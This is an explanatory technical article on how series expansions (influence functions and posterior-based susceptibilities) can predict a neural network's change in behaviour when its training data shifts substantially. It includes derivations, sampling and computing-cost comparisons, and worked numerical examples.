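# Predicting model behaviour under large distribution shifts: first-order and higher-order expansions

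## What is being predicted when the data changes

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets using a large body of examples. Different examples would have led to different weights and different behaviour, including on inputs unlike anything in the training data. The reliable way to measure the difference is to train a second network on the changed data. A method that needs less computation treats the existing network's behaviour as a function of its training data and expands that function in a series around the original data. Statisticians have understood the first term of such a series for decades, and it works for small changes. For large changes, nobody yet knows how many terms a neural network needs, or whether any number would be enough.

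The training examples come from a probability distribution q, called the training distribution. A loss function scores the network's answer to one example, and a lower score is better. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next word. The loss L(w) of a network with weights w is its average score over q. The goal of training is to find weights with a low L(w), using a finite sample because q is unknown.

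A distribution shift is a change from q to another distribution, q′. Out-of-distribution generalisation is how well a network answers on inputs that q rarely or never produces. For example, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trained a classifier to predict readmission using the records of 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 US hospitals, and they note that a model fitted to one population of patients can do badly on another.

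Given records from a new hospital, we can ask how the existing model performs on the new patients. Its weights stay the same and only the inputs change, so we can find out by running it on a sample of the new records. We can also ask how the model would differ if, say, a fifth of its training records had come from the new hospital. A series expansion in the data is meant to estimate this difference when nobody has trained the second model.

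### The mixture path

A series needs a variable to expand in. The usual choice is the shift size h in the mixture path

q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′,

where h = 0 is the original data and h = 1 replaces it completely. To draw an example from q_h, draw from q′ with probability h and from q otherwise. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, use such mixtures to describe shifting a language model's data from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, towards GitHub code or legal documents.

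For a network with fixed weights, the average loss along this path is very simple. Let L′(w) be the average loss on q′, and let ΔL(w) = L′(w) − L(w) be the loss difference. An average over a mixture is the same mixture of the two averages, so

L_h(w) = (1 − h)L(w) + hL′(w) = L(w) + hΔL(w).

*Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026), a primer on the subject, starts from the same identity. With its weights fixed, a network that has a loss of 2.0 on q and 3.5 on q′ has a loss of 2.6 at h = 0.4. The loss is exactly linear in h all the way to h = 1, however different q and q′ are and however complicated the network is. Any curvature in the loss as h grows therefore comes from the weights changing through learning.

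Whether a fixed network's loss changes linearly depends on the path along which the data changes. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, vary a physical parameter instead, such as the probability that a lattice site is occupied. Along such a path, even a fixed network's loss is generally nonlinear.

A Taylor expansion rebuilds a smooth function near one point from its derivatives at that point. If f(h) is the behaviour of interest after training on q_h, then

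f(h) = f₀ + f₁h + f₂h² + …

Here f₀ is the current value, f₁ is the slope at h = 0 (the first-order response), and f₂ is half the second derivative there. Every coefficient is evaluated at h = 0, so the existing model might be enough to compute them.

A model with one weight shows where the higher terms come from. The model guesses a single number w, and its loss on an observation z is (w − z)². Suppose q has mean 0 and q′ has mean 1, both with variance 0.5. If the weight stays at 0, the best guess for q, the loss on the mixture is 0.5 + h, a straight line. Training on q_h moves the best guess to w = h, and the retrained model's loss on q′ is

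0.5 + (1 − h)² = 1.5 − 2h + h².

At h = 0.1, the first-order expansion gives 1.30, and the true value is 1.31. At h = 1, it gives −0.5, which is impossible for a squared error, and the true value is 0.5. Adding the second-order term makes the prediction exact because this loss is quadratic and the best weight changes in proportion to h, but neither condition is guaranteed for neural networks.

### A moving point and a reweighted cloud

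An observable φ(w) is any number computed from the weights w, such as the loss on a test set. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) studies reward models, which score candidate answers when developers train chatbots. Its observables are the losses on the easy, normal and hard parts of a benchmark. How we describe an observable's response to the data depends on how we represent the result of training.

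In the older picture, training returns a single best set of weights, w(h), for each h. As h grows, w(h) changes, and φ(w(h)) changes with it. The influence function is the first-order response in this picture. Koh and Liang derive it for a strictly convex loss, which is bowl-shaped with one lowest point. Neural networks don't satisfy that assumption. Their loss has flat directions, along which the weights can change with almost no effect on the loss, so there may be no unique w(h).

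The Bayesian picture replaces the point with a cloud, a probability distribution over weights near the trained weights w*. This is the local posterior:

p_h(w) ∝ exp(−nβL_h(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The first part of the exponent favours weights with low loss, and nβ, a sample size times an inverse temperature, sets how strongly. The second part, with strength γ, keeps the cloud near w*. The quantity to predict is now the average of φ over the cloud. Baker and colleagues keep the posterior local because they want to study one trained network and because sampling from the global posterior, which covers all weights, is infeasible. Wang and colleagues add that a neural network's global posterior may spread over many basins, which are regions of weight space around separate solutions.

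Because L_h is linear in h, a data shift of size h multiplies the probability of each set of weights w by exp(−nβhΔL(w)), up to a common factor. Weights that do relatively well on q′ gain probability and the others lose it, so the average of φ changes to the extent that φ and ΔL vary together across the cloud of weights. The first-order response of that average, divided by nβ, is the susceptibility.

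The reweighting is exact at every h, and only cutting off the series for the average introduces an approximation. But the strength of the reweighting depends on the product nβh. If two sets of weights have loss differences that are 0.01 apart and nβ = 1,000, a shift of h = 0.01 changes their relative probability by about 10%, while a shift of h = 1 changes it by a factor of about 22,000. Replacing the data can therefore change the cloud greatly even when the losses are almost equal.

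Elliott and Murfet show that where the loss has a single well-curved minimum, the slope of the posterior average matches the influence function to leading order as nβ grows. The posterior average also remains usable where flat directions leave the influence function undefined. However, the anchor keeps the posterior's centre short of the retrained weight, by an amount that grows with the shift. In the one-weight example, the posterior without an anchor would centre on the retrained weight, h. With the anchor it centres on 2nβh/(2nβ + γ), which is only h/2 if γ equals 2nβ.

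Retraining a network is a third case. An optimiser follows one path from one random start, and another run may end elsewhere. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) distinguishes the response of a localised posterior from what a network does when training continues. The paper also notes that susceptibilities come from sampling, so there are no independent training runs to compare for variation. Only experiments can show whether retrained networks end up where the reweighted posterior predicts.

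### What the series says about unfamiliar data

If the observable is the loss on q′ itself, the zeroth term is the present model's loss on q′ (in the cloud picture, the average of that loss over nearby weights). No expansion supplies this number, so someone has to collect examples from q′ and run the model on them. The first-order term is the initial rate at which the loss changes as q′ enters the training data, and the later terms describe how that rate changes. The first-order term also requires examples from q′, because it depends on how nearby weights perform on q′.

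The series predicts the effect of training on a distribution that nobody has sampled, but it cannot predict how a model will perform on that distribution.

The observable can also be the loss on a third distribution that neither q nor q′ covers, while the training data still shifts towards q′. Wang and colleagues do something close to this when they estimate how extra weight on each of 74,508 training pairs would change the losses on a separate benchmark. Here the series bears more directly on out-of-distribution generalisation, because it predicts how learning from one kind of data changes behaviour on another.

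### Reasons to predict instead of retraining

Koh and Liang wanted to avoid the computation of repeated retraining. Measuring the exact effect of one training example means deleting it and training again, so doing this for each of 20,000 patients takes 20,000 training runs. A developer choosing among many possible changes to a large model's data would also need one run per change, and each run would take much more computation.

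*You Are What You Eat*, a position paper by Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), argues that training data determines how a network generalises. Many sets of weights can reach the same low training loss while computing their answers in fundamentally different ways. Such networks can behave differently outside the training distribution, so good results on the usual tests give little assurance about what happens elsewhere. The paper argues that patterns in the data determine which way of computing a network acquires. It adds that most current methods for making AI systems do what people intend, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback, act by changing the effective data distribution. On this view, developers already program their models through the data, but without a good account of what a given change will do.

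There is direct evidence from small models. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were well formed, using data that two rules fit perfectly. They then tested the networks on strings where the rules disagree. Accuracy on those strings, averaged over 100 networks for each training set, was 0.310 with the original data. Adding one kind of string to the training data cut it to 0.004, and adding another kind raised it to 0.497, although both rules label all the added strings identically.

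The position paper also answers the objection that trial and error has worked well enough so far. It argues that early steam engines were also developed by tinkering, until higher pressures caused fatal accidents and engineers needed thermodynamics. This is a reason to want a theory of how data shapes behaviour, but it doesn't show whether a short series expansion could be part of one.

### From robust statistics to susceptibilities

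Differentiating with respect to data is much older than deep learning. In 1947 Richard von Mises published an asymptotic theory that treats a statistic as a function of the whole data distribution and relies on its derivatives. Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad observations cannot ruin. Koh and Liang trace them to Hampel's 1974 work and credit Cook and Weisberg's 1982 work with the formula for giving one observation more weight. Bayesian statisticians separately reached the corresponding result for posterior averages, which Gustafson studied in 1996 as local case sensitivity.

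Koh and Liang brought influence functions into modern machine learning in 2017, with a way to compute them without building the full matrix of second derivatives of the loss. They mostly tested the removal of a single training point. Removing one record from a dataset of 20,000 changes a share of 0.00005 of the data, which is far from h = 1.

In 2025 Baker and colleagues at the research organisation Timaeus introduced susceptibilities for neural networks. The name comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material magnetises in an applied field. They wanted to study a network's internal organisation, and the responses of the 16 attention heads in a small transformer did separate heads with different functions. In January 2026 Wang and Murfet reversed the calculation, starting with a desired change in the model and working out the change in data that should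 produce it. By September Wang and colleagues had retrained a reward model with 9 billion parameters on data reweighted in this way. In November Hitchcock and colleagues measured the response of a loss at many values of a data parameter and used it to predict which data would make a task easier to learn. They confirmed by retraining that networks given more of that data learned faster.

### The open question

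These neural-network results use first derivatives to predict the effects of finite and sometimes large changes to the data. Wang and Murfet say that we still need to understand when the linear approximation breaks down. It may have broken down in one of their own experiments, where they designed a set of extra bracket strings to raise a measure of complexity at one of the two solutions, but the measure fell at both. Wang and colleagues write that the linear regime is "not guaranteed" at the strength they used, which they chose by a sweep over settings. Success after such tuning supports the predicted direction of a change much more than its predicted size.

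Let f(h) be the average of an observable over networks retrained on q_h, and let T_k(h) be the series up to order k, with every term computed from the local posterior at h = 0. The question is whether, for shifts as large as h = 0.5 or h = 1 and for k no greater than two or three, the error T_k(h) − f(h) is small compared with the whole change f(h) − f(0), and whether computing T_k(h) takes less compute than retraining. For the error to be small, the low-order terms must reproduce the average over the reweighted posterior at that h, and that average must match what retraining produces.

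## Computing the first-order response

The first-order prediction is the straight line f₀ + f₁h. Its slope f₁ depends on the inverse of an enormous matrix if training returns a single best set of weights. If training instead returns a distribution over weights, f₁ is a covariance, which we can estimate by sampling.

### Differentiating the best weights

Suppose that training finds a minimum w(h) of the mixture loss L + hΔL, and write w* for w(0). At a minimum, the gradient (the vector of derivatives with respect to each weight) is zero:

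∇L(w(h)) + h∇ΔL(w(h)) = 0.

This holds for every h, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to h is zero too. At h = 0 that derivative gives

Hw′ + ∇ΔL(w*) = 0,

where w′ is the rate at which the best weights move and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L at w*. If H has an inverse, then

w′ = −H⁻¹∇ΔL(w*).

The chain rule turns this movement into a change in the observable:

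f₁ = ∇φ(w*)ᵀw′ = −∇φ(w*)ᵀH⁻¹∇ΔL(w*).

This is the influence function. −∇ΔL is the new data's push on the weights, and H⁻¹ divides that push in each direction by the curvature of the old loss in that direction. The same push therefore moves the weights 100 times as far in a direction with curvature 0.01 as in one with curvature 1. In the earlier one-weight example, H = 2 and ∇ΔL = −2, so w′ = 1. The loss on q′ has gradient −2 at the old weight, so its slope in h is −2 × 1 = −2, which matches the linear term of the expansion 1.5 − 2h + h².

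*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* describes the calculation as a single Newton step. It approximates the old loss with a quadratic around w*, adds a linear term for the new data, and moves the weights to the new minimum. *RelatIF* (2020), which uses influence functions to find the training examples that explain a prediction, derives the same formula by giving one example an extra weight ε. Deleting one of n examples corresponds to ε = −1/n.

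The derivation assumes that w* is a minimum and that H is invertible. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* that an invertible Hessian guarantees exactly one minimum near w* as long as the change in the data is small enough. Neural networks have flat directions, along which the curvature is zero, so their Hessians are not invertible.

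### Differentiating the posterior average

Baker and colleagues avoid the Hessian by differentiating an average. Write the average of φ over the local posterior as a ratio of two integrals,

⟨φ⟩_h = N(h)/Z(h),

where N(h) is the integral of φ(w)exp(−nβL_h(w)) times the anchor that keeps the weights near w*, and Z(h) is the same integral without φ. The anchor doesn't depend on h. Differentiating the exponential multiplies the integrand by −nβΔL(w), so at h = 0

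N′/Z = −nβ⟨φΔL⟩ and Z′/Z = −nβ⟨ΔL⟩.

The quotient rule combines them:

d⟨φ⟩/dh = −nβ(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩) = −nβ Cov[φ, ΔL].

Dividing by nβ gives the susceptibility, χ = −Cov[φ, ΔL]. The derivation requires neither inverting a matrix nor assuming that w* is a minimum. It also holds at other values of h, as long as the covariance is taken over the posterior at that h. Hitchcock and colleagues define the susceptibility this way at every point on their path, with the rate of change of the loss in place of ΔL.

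We can determine the response to new data from a measurement on the old data because the posterior at h = 0 already contains many slightly different networks that do about equally well on q, and the shift only reweights them. If φ and ΔL are uncorrelated across these networks, the average of φ doesn't change at first order, however much φ and ΔL each vary.

Physicists know this result as the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. Elliott and Murfet illustrate it with a simulated magnet, a 20 × 20 grid of spins that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. They divided the grid into left and right halves with a wall that had a single gap, then recorded the spins' fluctuations with no field applied. At some temperatures, the covariance of one chosen spin in the left half with that half's total was more than 25 times its covariance with the right half's total. By the theorem, a weak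 field on that spin would change the left half's magnetisation more than 25 times as much as the right half's.

### A covariance from six sets of weights

Suppose a sampler has drawn six sets of weights from the local posterior. For each set, we measure the loss difference ΔL and an observable φ, here the loss on a third dataset. The mean of ΔL is 0.55 and the mean of φ is 1.40.

| Sample | ΔL | φ | ΔL − mean | φ − mean | Product |
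|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.30 | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 1.37 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 1.36 | −0.01 | −0.04 | 0.0004 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 1.45 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 1.44 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.0012 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 1.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.0040 |

The products add up to 0.0120, so the covariance is 0.0120/6 = 0.002 and the susceptibility is −0.002. (Kreer and colleagues divide by one less than the number of samples, which would give 0.0024 here. With hundreds of samples, the difference is almost zero.) If nβ = 100, the slope of the average is −100 × 0.002 = −0.2. Moving a tenth of the training data to q′ should therefore lower the average of φ from 1.40 to 1.38.

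With only six samples, we can check this against the exact reweighting. At h = 0.1, each sample's weight is proportional to exp(−10ΔL), so the first sample counts about 2.7 times as much as the last. The reweighted average is 1.3801, almost exactly the linear estimate. At h = 1, the linear estimate is 1.20, which no reweighting of these samples could produce because every φ is at least 1.30.

### Where the two formulas agree

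As nβ grows, the posterior contracts around w*. If H is invertible, the cloud approaches a Gaussian distribution centred on w* whose covariance matrix is (nβH)⁻¹, so it is narrow where the loss is steep and wide where the loss is shallow. Over such a small region φ and ΔL are nearly linear, and the covariance of two linear functions is

Cov[φ, ΔL] ≈ ∇φᵀ(nβH)⁻¹∇ΔL.

Multiplying the leading term of the covariance by −nβ cancels its factor of 1/(nβ) and leaves the influence function. Elliott and Murfet show that the rest of the covariance is of order 1/(nβ)², so the two slopes differ by order 1/(nβ). In the one-weight example without an anchor, the two slopes are equal: the weight has variance 1/(2nβ), the covariance between the loss on q′ and ΔL is 2/(nβ), and the slope is −2 at every nβ.

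Kreer and colleagues work out part of the remainder, which involves the second derivatives of φ and of the loss on the added example, so they describe the covariance as a higher-order generalisation of the influence function. The extra orders are in the displacement of the weights, but the covariance is still only a first derivative with respect to the shift size h. A prediction that uses it in place of the influence function is therefore still linear in h.

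The remainder matters most when the gradient of φ is zero at w*, since the influence function is then also zero. This is the case when φ is the training loss. Elliott and Murfet find that the training loss's response to a data shift depends partly on its third derivatives. To study attention heads, Baker and colleagues use a related observable, the rise in training loss when only one head's weights vary.

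### What happens in flat directions

When H has a zero eigenvalue, H⁻¹ doesn't exist, but the covariance still does if the anchor or higher derivatives of the loss limit how far the cloud spreads in the flat directions.

The toy loss L(w) = w⁴ has no curvature at its minimum, w = 0. With ΔL(w) = −w, the minimum of w⁴ − hw is at the cube root of h/4, which has infinite slope at h = 0. By contrast, the posterior without an anchor has a variance of about 0.338/√(nβ), so the average weight responds at a finite rate of about 0.338√(nβ). This rate is 3.38 for nβ = 100 and 33.8 for nβ = 10,000. With an invertible Hessian, nβ would cancel from the leading term of the slope, but here it remains, so the computed response depends partly on the choice of nβ.

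The anchor's strength γ has a similar effect. It changes the covariance matrix of the Gaussian cloud to (nβH + γI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, and the slope becomes

−∇φᵀ(H + (γ/nβ)I)⁻¹∇ΔL.

Users of influence functions had already adopted nearly the same formula as a practical fix called damping, which adds a small constant to every curvature so that the matrix has an inverse. Kreer and colleagues derive the correspondence between the two formulas, so the anchor can also be interpreted as a penalty for moving away from w*.

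Damping can be large. Wang and colleagues sampled around their 9-billion-parameter reward model with γ = 50,000 and nβ = 300, which in the Gaussian approximation adds about 167 to every curvature. A direction with curvature 1 would then contribute 168 times less to the slope than without the anchor. The covariance is still the exact slope for the anchored posterior, but it could be far from the slope for retrained networks, which have no anchor.

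### The response to one example

Let q′ be a distribution that always produces the same example z. Its average loss is just ℓ_z(w), the loss on that example, so the susceptibility is

χ_z(φ) = −Cov[φ, ℓ_z − L].

If φ is a loss, giving z more weight raises the loss when the value is positive and lowers it when the value is negative.

Kreer and colleagues arrive at almost the same quantity from data attribution, the problem of tracing a model's behaviour to particular training examples. Their Bayesian influence function is the derivative of the posterior average of φ with respect to the weight of one training example, z. When every example has weight one, this derivative equals −Cov[φ, ℓ_z]. The local version uses the anchored posterior. The formula has no L because the weight on z increases without reducing the weight on the other examples, whereas the mixture path keeps the total weight fixed.

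For a general q′, the loss difference ΔL is the average of ℓ_z − L over examples drawn from q′. Covariance is linear, so the average can move outside it:

χ(φ; q′) = average of χ_z(φ) over z drawn from q′.

If 70% of the examples in q′ each have a susceptibility of −0.004 and the other 30% each have 0.002, the susceptibility for q′ is the average, −0.0022. Averaging over q gives zero, because replacing data with more of the same changes nothing. Once we know χ_z for a large pool of examples, we can predict the first-order effect of any mixture of them without sampling again. Wang and colleagues used such single-example responses to calculate the new weights for their training pairs.

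Only the first-order term is additive in this way. The second-order term contains the square of ΔL, and because ΔL is an average over examples, its square includes a product for every pair of examples. Two examples can therefore strengthen or cancel each other's effects, which single-example responses cannot show.

In the one-weight model, the original data has mean 0, and the loss on that data is 0.5 + w², where w is the weight. Suppose that source A has mean 1 and source B has mean −1. Replacing a share h of the data with A moves the best weight to h, and replacing the same share with B moves it to −h. Either change raises the loss on the original data by h². Replacing that share with an equal mixture of A and B leaves the best weight at 0, so the loss doesn't rise, although the average of the two separate effects is h². The first-order responses of the loss are all zero, so they add up,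 and additivity fails only at second order.

### Sampling near the trained weights

To estimate a covariance over the local posterior, we need samples from it. Baker and colleagues, Kreer and colleagues and Wang and colleagues all use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011. It resembles ordinary training with added noise. Starting from w*, each step is

w_new = w − (ε/2)[nβ∇L_m(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise,

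where L_m is the average loss on a small random batch of m training examples, ε is the step size and the noise is Gaussian with variance ε. The gradient term pulls the weights towards low loss, the anchor term pulls them back towards w*, and the noise keeps them moving. With suitable settings, the sampler visits each region about as often as the posterior gives it probability.

At regular intervals, the program runs the network with its current weights and records φ and the loss on every example of interest. Researchers usually run several independent chains of steps and often discard the early steps of each chain. Wang and colleagues used 4 chains and recorded 100 samples from each, with 30 steps between samples. The rest of the calculation is the same as in the table above, but with hundreds or thousands of rows.

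Using a finite number of samples introduces noise, which more samples reduce. With 400 independent samples, two uncorrelated quantities will typically show a correlation of about ±0.05. Consecutive samples in a chain resemble each other, so the noise is larger than with the same number of independent samples.

Wang and colleagues note that Langevin sampling with a constant step size has a bias that remains however long the sampler runs. The usual convergence proofs also rely on assumptions that probably fail in a loss landscape with flat directions. Kreer and colleagues add that nobody has a rigorous rule for choosing nβ and γ, which help define the local posterior. When they fine-tuned a language model with 14 million parameters, the sampled estimates predicted the results of retraining less accurately than a Hessian-based method did, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling.

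The finite training set introduces another error, because the theory uses the average loss over the whole distribution q, while the sampler can use only the loss on the examples it has. Elliott and Murfet report a proof that the estimate converges to the right value as nβ grows while β shrinks to zero. The bias for a dataset of fixed size remains poorly understood. Estimating the mean loss from batches can also introduce a small error. It made the weights that Wang and colleagues computed average 0.966 instead of exactly 1, and they rescaled the training loss to correct for this.

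### Approximating the inverse Hessian

The alternative is to keep the influence function and approximate H⁻¹. A model with 9 billion weights has a Hessian with about 8 × 10¹⁹ entries, so it is too large to store or invert. However, multiplying the Hessian by a vector takes only about as long as computing a gradient. Koh and Liang use such products to solve for H⁻¹∇φ iteratively, once for each observable, and then take the dot product of the solution with each training example's gradient.

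For larger networks, Kreer and colleagues compare their method with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). EK-FAC ignores the interactions between layers and builds each layer's block of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices, which take little compute to invert. This simplification causes an error that fitting the matrices to more data does not remove. EK-FAC also covers only linear and convolutional layers. A newer method, ASTRA, starts from EK-FAC and corrects it over hundreds of further steps for each query.

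Cruder methods use less information about the curvature. TRAK randomly projects the gradients into a lower-dimensional space and corrects for curvature there. GradSim drops the inverse Hessian and takes the dot product of the two gradients. A heavily damped influence function does nearly the same, because adding a large constant to every curvature makes the differences between them relatively small. A strong anchor also adds a large constant, so it can make sampling give results similar to GradSim's while using more compute.

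### What the calculation costs

The compute needed for sampling grows with the number of recorded samples times the number of examples whose losses we want. EK-FAC needs a lot of compute up front, and this amount rises steeply with layer width, but each further query takes relatively little. On an image classifier with about 2 million weights, Kreer and colleagues found EK-FAC around five times faster than sampling. On the largest language models in their comparison, with 400 training sequences and 18 queries, sampling was about 100 times faster.

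Wang and colleagues used about 2,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia B200 chips to estimate the susceptibilities for the 9-billion-parameter reward model. Most of that time probably went to evaluating losses. Evaluating all 74,508 training pairs at each of 400 samples takes about 30 million loss evaluations, or 400 passes through the data, whereas training the reward model took one pass. If a training step takes about three times as much computation as a loss evaluation, the estimate takes about as much computation as 130 training runs. Testing each pair by retraining would take 74,508 runs.

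For a single proposed change, we could skip the separate losses and evaluate only moderately sized samples from q and q′. But the sampler alone processes 192,000 pairs (12,000 steps of 16 pairs each), about two and a half times as many as a full retraining of this model. For such a short fine-tuning run, it would take less computation to make the change and retrain. Sampling saves computation when there are many changes to compare, or when the original training was much longer than the sampling, as it is when a language model is trained from scratch.

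## How large a shift the first-order answer covers

Once we have the slope f₁, multiplying it by h = 1 takes no more computation than multiplying it by h = 0.01. But the error, which is negligible for a small enough shift, can exceed the true change for a large one.

### The remainder

The error of the first-order expansion is its remainder,

R(h) = f(h) − f₀ − f₁h.

If f has a continuous second derivative f″, Taylor's theorem gives the error as R(h) = ½f″(c)h² for some c between 0 and h. Halving a small shift therefore cuts the error to about a quarter and the predicted change to a half, so the relative error also roughly halves. Because the theorem doesn't identify c, bounding the error requires a bound on f″ along the whole path from 0 to h, which measurements at h = 0 alone can't provide.

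The remainder also equals the accumulated change in the slope:

R(h) = ∫₀ʰ (f′(t) − f′(0)) dt.

For a posterior average, f′(t) is −nβ times the covariance of φ and ΔL over the posterior at shift t. If that covariance stays constant as the posterior changes with t, the first-order prediction is exact. Otherwise, the error comes from changes in the covariance.

How small h must be depends on the model. Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, derived an explicit bound for models whose Hessian is invertible (the infinitesimal jackknife is an older name for the same linear approximation). They measure a change in the data by a number δ, which bounds how much the change alters the average gradient and the average Hessian at any weights. On the mixture path, these alterations are h∇ΔL and h∇²ΔL, so δ is proportional to h but also depends on how q and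 q′ differ. The error in the predicted weights is at most

2C²Kδ²,

where C bounds the size of the inverse Hessian, and K grows with C, with the number of weights and with how quickly the Hessian varies. The bound holds only while δ is below a threshold that falls as C rises.

The first-order bound in *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2019) grows with the square of δ and the cube of C. If the smallest curvature of the loss is ten times lower, C is ten times larger, and the bound can be up to 1,000 times larger for the same change in the data. If the loss is perfectly flat in some direction, C is infinite and there is no guarantee at any δ.

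The share of the data that changes is a poor substitute for such a measure. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) reports that removing less than 1% of the sample reversed certain findings of high-profile economics studies, even where the standard errors were small.

### Measuring a shift against the posterior

Because a shift reweights the cloud by exp(−nβhΔL), its effect depends on how much that exponent varies across the cloud. That gives a natural measure of its size, the reweighting strength

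s = nβ · h · sd(ΔL),

where sd(ΔL) is the standard deviation of the loss difference over the local posterior at h = 0. The samples that give the slope also give sd(ΔL), so s needs no extra computation.

At s = 0.1, weights whose ΔL is one standard deviation above average lose about 10% of their probability relative to average weights. At s = 1 they lose 63%. If ΔL is roughly Gaussian across the cloud, its average falls by s standard deviations, so the old and new clouds still overlap a good deal near s = 1. At s = 3, only about one in 740 of the old samples has a ΔL as low as the new average, so the measured covariance comes almost entirely from weights that have little probability after the shift.

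We can also write the first-order change in terms of s:

f₁h = −s · corr(φ, ΔL) · sd(φ).

A correlation is at most 1 in size, so the first-order term is at most s standard deviations of φ. The second-order term is typically of order s² standard deviations. At s = 0.1, the first-order term is at most a tenth of a standard deviation, and the second-order term is typically about a hundredth. The two terms can be equally large near s = 1, which is roughly where the linear prediction stops being safe by default. If φ and ΔL are only weakly correlated, the second-order term can dominate even at small s.

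For example, in the earlier covariance calculation with six sampled sets of weights, nβ = 100 and sd(ΔL) is 0.034, so s = 3.4h.

| h | s | Linear prediction of φ | Exact reweighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.400 | 1.400 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 1.380 | 1.380 |
| 0.29 | 0.99 | 1.342 | 1.349 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 1.200 | 1.310 |

At s = 0.99 the linear prediction overstates the change by 14%, and at s = 3.4 by a factor of 2.2.

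In real networks s can easily be large. At the nβ of 300 that Wang and colleagues used for their reward model, replacing the data completely gives s = 1 if sd(ΔL) is only 0.0033. They chose the weights on their training pairs so that, to first order, the loss would rise by about 2 on the easy part of the benchmark and fall by about 1 on the normal part and 2 on the hard part. For comparison, a reward model that scores both answers equally has a loss of 0.69. They note that these changes are comparable to the losses themselves and far above the posterior's fluctuations. Since a first-order change cannot exceed s posterior standard deviations, s must have been far above 1. They therefore rely on the linear theory only for the direction of the intervention and describe its usefulness at this strength as an empirical finding.

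A stronger anchor narrows the cloud, which lowers sd(ΔL) and therefore s, but it doesn't change how far a retrained network moves. So if the anchor is strong, a low s is weak evidence about retraining.

### Two parabolas

Suppose that a model has one weight w. Its old loss is the parabola ½kw², which has curvature k and its minimum at 0. The new loss is ½rk(w − a)², which has its minimum at a and r times the curvature. The best weight for the mixture makes the derivative zero:

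(1 − h)kw + hrk(w − a) = 0.

Solving for w gives

w(h) = arh / (1 + (r − 1)h).

The slope at h = 0 is ar, so the first-order answer is arh. The table gives both for three values of r, in units of a.

| h | r = 1/4: predicted | true | r = 1: predicted | true | r = 4: predicted | true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.027 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
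| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

With equal curvatures, the first-order answer is exact at every h, including h = 1, where the data is completely replaced. With r = 4, it is 30% too high at h = 0.1 and four times the true value at h = 1. With r = 1/4, it is too low.

The first-order answer divides the new data's pull on the weight by the old curvature, k. The curvature of the mixture is k(1 + (r − 1)h), so a sharply curved new loss makes the whole loss stiffer as h grows, and the weight moves less than predicted. (Higher-order terms depend on the new curvature too, so they can correct for it when h is small.)

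The ratio of the prediction to the true value is 1 + (r − 1)h, which doesn't depend on a. Moving the new minimum ten times further away therefore makes the absolute error ten times larger but leaves the relative error the same. To keep the relative error within 10%, h can be at most 0.033 if r = 4, but it can reach 1 if r = 1.1. The error therefore depends on the change in curvature as well as the size of the shift. This is a particular problem in directions where the old loss is nearly flat. If the old curvature is a hundredth of the new one, the first-order answer is about twice the true value at h = 0.01.

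The example also shows that s alone does not determine how accurate the prediction is. Without an anchor, the posterior is a Gaussian with standard deviation σ = 1/√(nβk) and mean exactly w(h). When the posterior is narrow, s is close to arh/σ, the predicted movement divided by the posterior's width. Take k = 2, a = 1 and nβ = 100, so σ = 0.071. With r = 1, a complete replacement has s = 14, and the prediction of the average weight is still exact. With r = 4, s reaches 1 at h = 0.018, where the prediction is only 5% too high. A large s means that the posterior has moved well outside the region where we measured the covariance. Whether the covariance is different there depends on the shape of the losses.

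### Removing whole groups of training data

Hampel and co-authors wrote in 1986 that "bold extrapolations" to large changes in the data were often still useful. Koh, Ang and colleagues tested this in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) by removing up to a quarter of the training data at once.

The experiments used five datasets: hospital readmissions, spam emails, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and sentences about chemicals and diseases. The training sets had between 1,800 and 55,000 examples. Every model was a logistic regression or its extension to several classes, with a penalty on large weights. These models have a convex loss with a single minimum, so retraining always leads to the same solution.

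For each dataset they built about 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. To make the approximation as inaccurate as possible, they chose many groups whose members should affect the model in similar ways, such as examples with similar features, similar gradients or a strong influence on the same test example, and they added random groups for comparison. They then retrained the model without each group and measured how much this changed a test prediction, the loss on a test example and the loss on the removed examples.

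Removing a share p of the data is equivalent to a shift of size h = −p/(1 − p) towards the removed group's own distribution. The largest groups have p = 1/4, which gives h = −1/3. This is a substantial shift, but far from a complete replacement of the original distribution.

The predicted and actual effects ranked the groups similarly. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical, was between 0.89 and 0.99 across the datasets and observables. But the absolute and relative errors were often large, and the predictions usually had the right sign but were too small. Part of the correlation may reflect group size, because the largest groups were 100 times the size of the smallest and larger groups tend to have larger effects. The researchers partly guarded against this by including small groups with a high average influence.

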